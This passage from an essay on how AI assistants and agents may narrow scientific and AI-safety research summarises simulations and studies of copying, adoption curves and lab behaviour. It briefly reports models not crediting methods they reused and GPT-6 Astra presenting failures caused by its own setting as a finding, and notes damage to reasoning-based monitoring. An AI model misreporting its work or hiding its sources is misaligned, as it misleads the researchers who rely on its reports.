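Some of that loss was harmless, because agents were moving to a better solution. The advice did harm in two ways. Agents who followed good advice could all settle on the same solution too early, as in the simulations of copying the best. Agents who got unsuitable advice rejected it, but they had wasted a round they could have spent exploring. Communities whose members had broad expertise had the most to lose. They gained from the assistant early on but often finished worse than they would have without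 it.

In one of two remedies that Fazelpour and colleagues tried, the assistant picked a random agent from the top tenth and recommended that agent's choices. This helped under the same conditions as uniform advice, and it kept helping at higher rates of use when the two halves were fully separate. It did not help agents whose circumstances didn't suit the advice.

A personalised assistant looked at an agent's own 20 choices and suggested the single change that would help the agent most. This improved results across a much wider range of problems, and it preserved or slightly increased diversity at low rates of use. It worked best when agents spent their own time on the choices the assistant couldn't help with.

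The personalised assistant had an unrealistic advantage because it knew everything about each agent's situation and the exact effect of every change it considered. Results got only slightly worse when it sometimes made mistakes. The agents also knew immediately whether advice had helped. Fazelpour and colleagues expect bad advice to do far more harm in real science, where people may not notice the problem for years. This risk would be especially high for safety researchers.

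The parts of safety research also affect one another. When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning during training, it damaged a method of monitoring. An assistant that recommended the most successful training recipe without knowing how a lab monitors its models could cause similar damage.

The uniform assistant in this model amounts to payoff-biased copying, because it passes the leader's choices on to everyone. A real assistant learns mostly from published text, so it may favour whatever is common there, which would be closer to conformist copying. Either way, a researcher could adopt a rival lab's method without knowing where it came from.

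Safety researchers don't all use the same AI assistant. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic presumably rely mainly on their own companies' models. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and most outside researchers choose among the same few products.

### What AI has done to other sciences

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) looked for narrowing in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI identified about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, got almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders more than a year earlier.

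The researchers then used software to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects are close together. Samples of papers that used AI covered a range about 4.6% smaller than samples of other papers did. Their range was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so more people were working on the same popular topics without building on one another's results.

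Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the finding doesn't mean that science as a whole shrank by 4.6%. Hao and colleagues also can't be sure that AI caused the differences. For instance, ambitious scientists may have adopted it sooner, although the career advantages remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers.

In most of the papers, scientists used AI to analyse data rather than to ask an assistant what to study. The narrowing most likely happened because AI drew scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Prestige and funding priorities had almost no connection with where they used AI.

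AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect on biology. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no such shift in early drug development. Both studies make sense if scientists choose topics that have data available, since AlphaFold supplied predicted structures for proteins that had no known structure.

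AI safety researchers have a lot of data on how chatbots respond to harmful requests and very little on how a model might deceive people over several months. AI tools that analyse existing data would therefore tend to favour work on chatbots. Tools that could run long, realistic experiments might help correct this imbalance.

### Models that reuse old methods

The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a new machine learning technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to find a better way of training a model after its main training run. It compared their results with SDPO, a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had encountered.

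Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's method achieved about 15% of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. It seems to have been based on earlier methods that Sol had access to. Both models barely acknowledged existing work in their write-ups. The later GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a partial version of SDPO but didn't mention it.

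*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports later tests on Epoch AI's own work, in which none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

Most human work reuses ideas too, as the MATLAB contests showed. But thousands of researchers may now get their ideas from a few models, and so reuse the same ideas. Owen and Bye also stress that models are improving fast, so agents may soon contribute more new ideas.

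AI agents could also narrow research by making some kinds of it cheaper. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on Epoch AI's work. In an earlier round of these tests, models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that need judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, set a limit so low in one experiment that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. If a lab can hand well-defined projects to agents but has to pay people for the rest, it will be tempted to do more of the well-defined ones.

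### Working backwards from adoption data

Researchers in cultural evolution often know when people took up a practice but not why, so they compare the data with what different copying rules would produce. If a fixed share of the teams that don't yet use a method discover it for themselves in each round, most of the adoption comes early. If that share is 10%, then 10% of teams use the method after one round, 19% after two and 27% after three. Payoff-biased copying produces an S-shaped curve instead.

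Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, found that models of individual learning don't generally produce S-shaped adoption curves, while models of biased copying consistently do, especially if they include conformity. Since real innovations usually follow S-shaped curves, this suggests that copying is common. But an S-shaped curve doesn't prove that a particular method spread by copying. Suppose computing gets cheaper every year, so that a few labs can afford a method early, most a little later, and a few later still. If each lab adopts the method once it can afford to, adoption follows an S-shaped curve even if nobody copies.

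Another approach is to compare what people copy with what they would copy at random. *Random Drift versus Selection in Academic Vocabulary* (Bentley, 2008) does this for keywords in academic papers. Under random copying, a keyword's popularity rises and falls by chance, so a keyword that does much better than chance allows must have been selected for some advantage. In four case studies, Bentley found stronger signs of selection in the physical sciences than in the social sciences.

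Someone could run the same test on terms such as "sparse autoencoder" in safety papers. A positive result would show that researchers favoured the term, but not whether they did so because the method worked, a famous lab used it or a funder paid for it.

Different processes can also leave the same pattern. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* therefore recommends using data to rule out unlikely explanations instead of looking for the one that fits. *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission* examines people who copy at random but only from a limited group, such as those of a certain age. The limit affects what spreads even though these people don't prefer any practice. The same could be true of AI labs that pay attention to only two or three rivals.

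Many of these methods also assume that a population has reached a steady state. Crema, Kandler and Shennan (2016), in *Revealing patterns of cultural transmission from frequency data*, argue that this assumption was unjustified for decorations on Neolithic pottery from western Germany and can lead to wrong conclusions. The assumption would be even harder to justify for AI safety research, which is growing quickly and whose main methods are only a few years old.

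Dates and documents have already ruled out some explanations for the labs' choices, without any analysis of the shape of an adoption curve. One is the idea that ChatGPT's success led the first labs to adopt preference training.

### Too few labs

Mesoudi's curve for postage stamps was based on 37 countries, but only about five labs build the most capable models. The 40% of teams in the earlier example would be two of those five labs. On average, one round of payoff-biased copying would add about 0.25 labs to those two, and one round of conformist copying would remove about 0.05. In most rounds the number would not change under either rule, and a single lab's switch could be due to chance.

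When there are only a few labs, even an order of adoption that perfectly fits the movement of staff might be weak evidence that staff moves spread a method. Suppose one lab invents a method, and two of the other four labs employ people who used to work there. If those two adopt the method before the other two, staff moves would seem to have spread it, but a random order would produce the same result one time in six. With ten other labs, five of them employing former staff of the inventor, the chance of those five all adopting first would be one in 252.

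Combining several methods gives more data, but less than it seems to, because the same few labs are involved every time. If the labs with the closest ties to the inventor are also the richest, they may adopt each method first because they can afford to.

Researchers could study teams instead of labs. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that researchers there largely decide for themselves what to work on. If so, a lab's adoption of a method is the result of many smaller decisions. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic alone. These teams share a budget and talk to one another, so they aren't independent cases, but studying them could show whether a method spread through the lab gradually or was ordered by management.

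### Records that would help

Citations show which earlier work a team knew about, and their dates can rule out some of the ways an idea might have spread. But people cite papers out of politeness and leave out things they heard in conversation. AI agents that don't credit their sources will make citations even less reliable. Similar code is harder to explain without copying, which is why the MATLAB contests revealed so much about it, but labs keep most of their code private.

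Records of staff moves could help to distinguish copying from similarity that comes from a shared source. If a lab starts work on a method soon after hiring someone who used it elsewhere, and before any impressive results are public, the new employee is the more likely source. If the work starts just after a rival's announcement and nobody has changed jobs, copying is more likely. Lists of who supervised whom in training programmes would help in the same way to identify the influence of shared teachers, as would grant records with amounts and dates for shared funders.

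The most useful evidence would be internal documents from the time of a decision. A project proposal might mention a competitor's test score, a customer's complaint or a new law. Nanda and colleagues' published account of why Google DeepMind took up sparse autoencoders and later cut back is the closest available, but they wrote it after they knew how the work had turned out. Internal documents would also show which methods a team considered and rejected, which published papers almost never do. Labs could keep such documents now and release them in a few years, when competitors would have little use for them.
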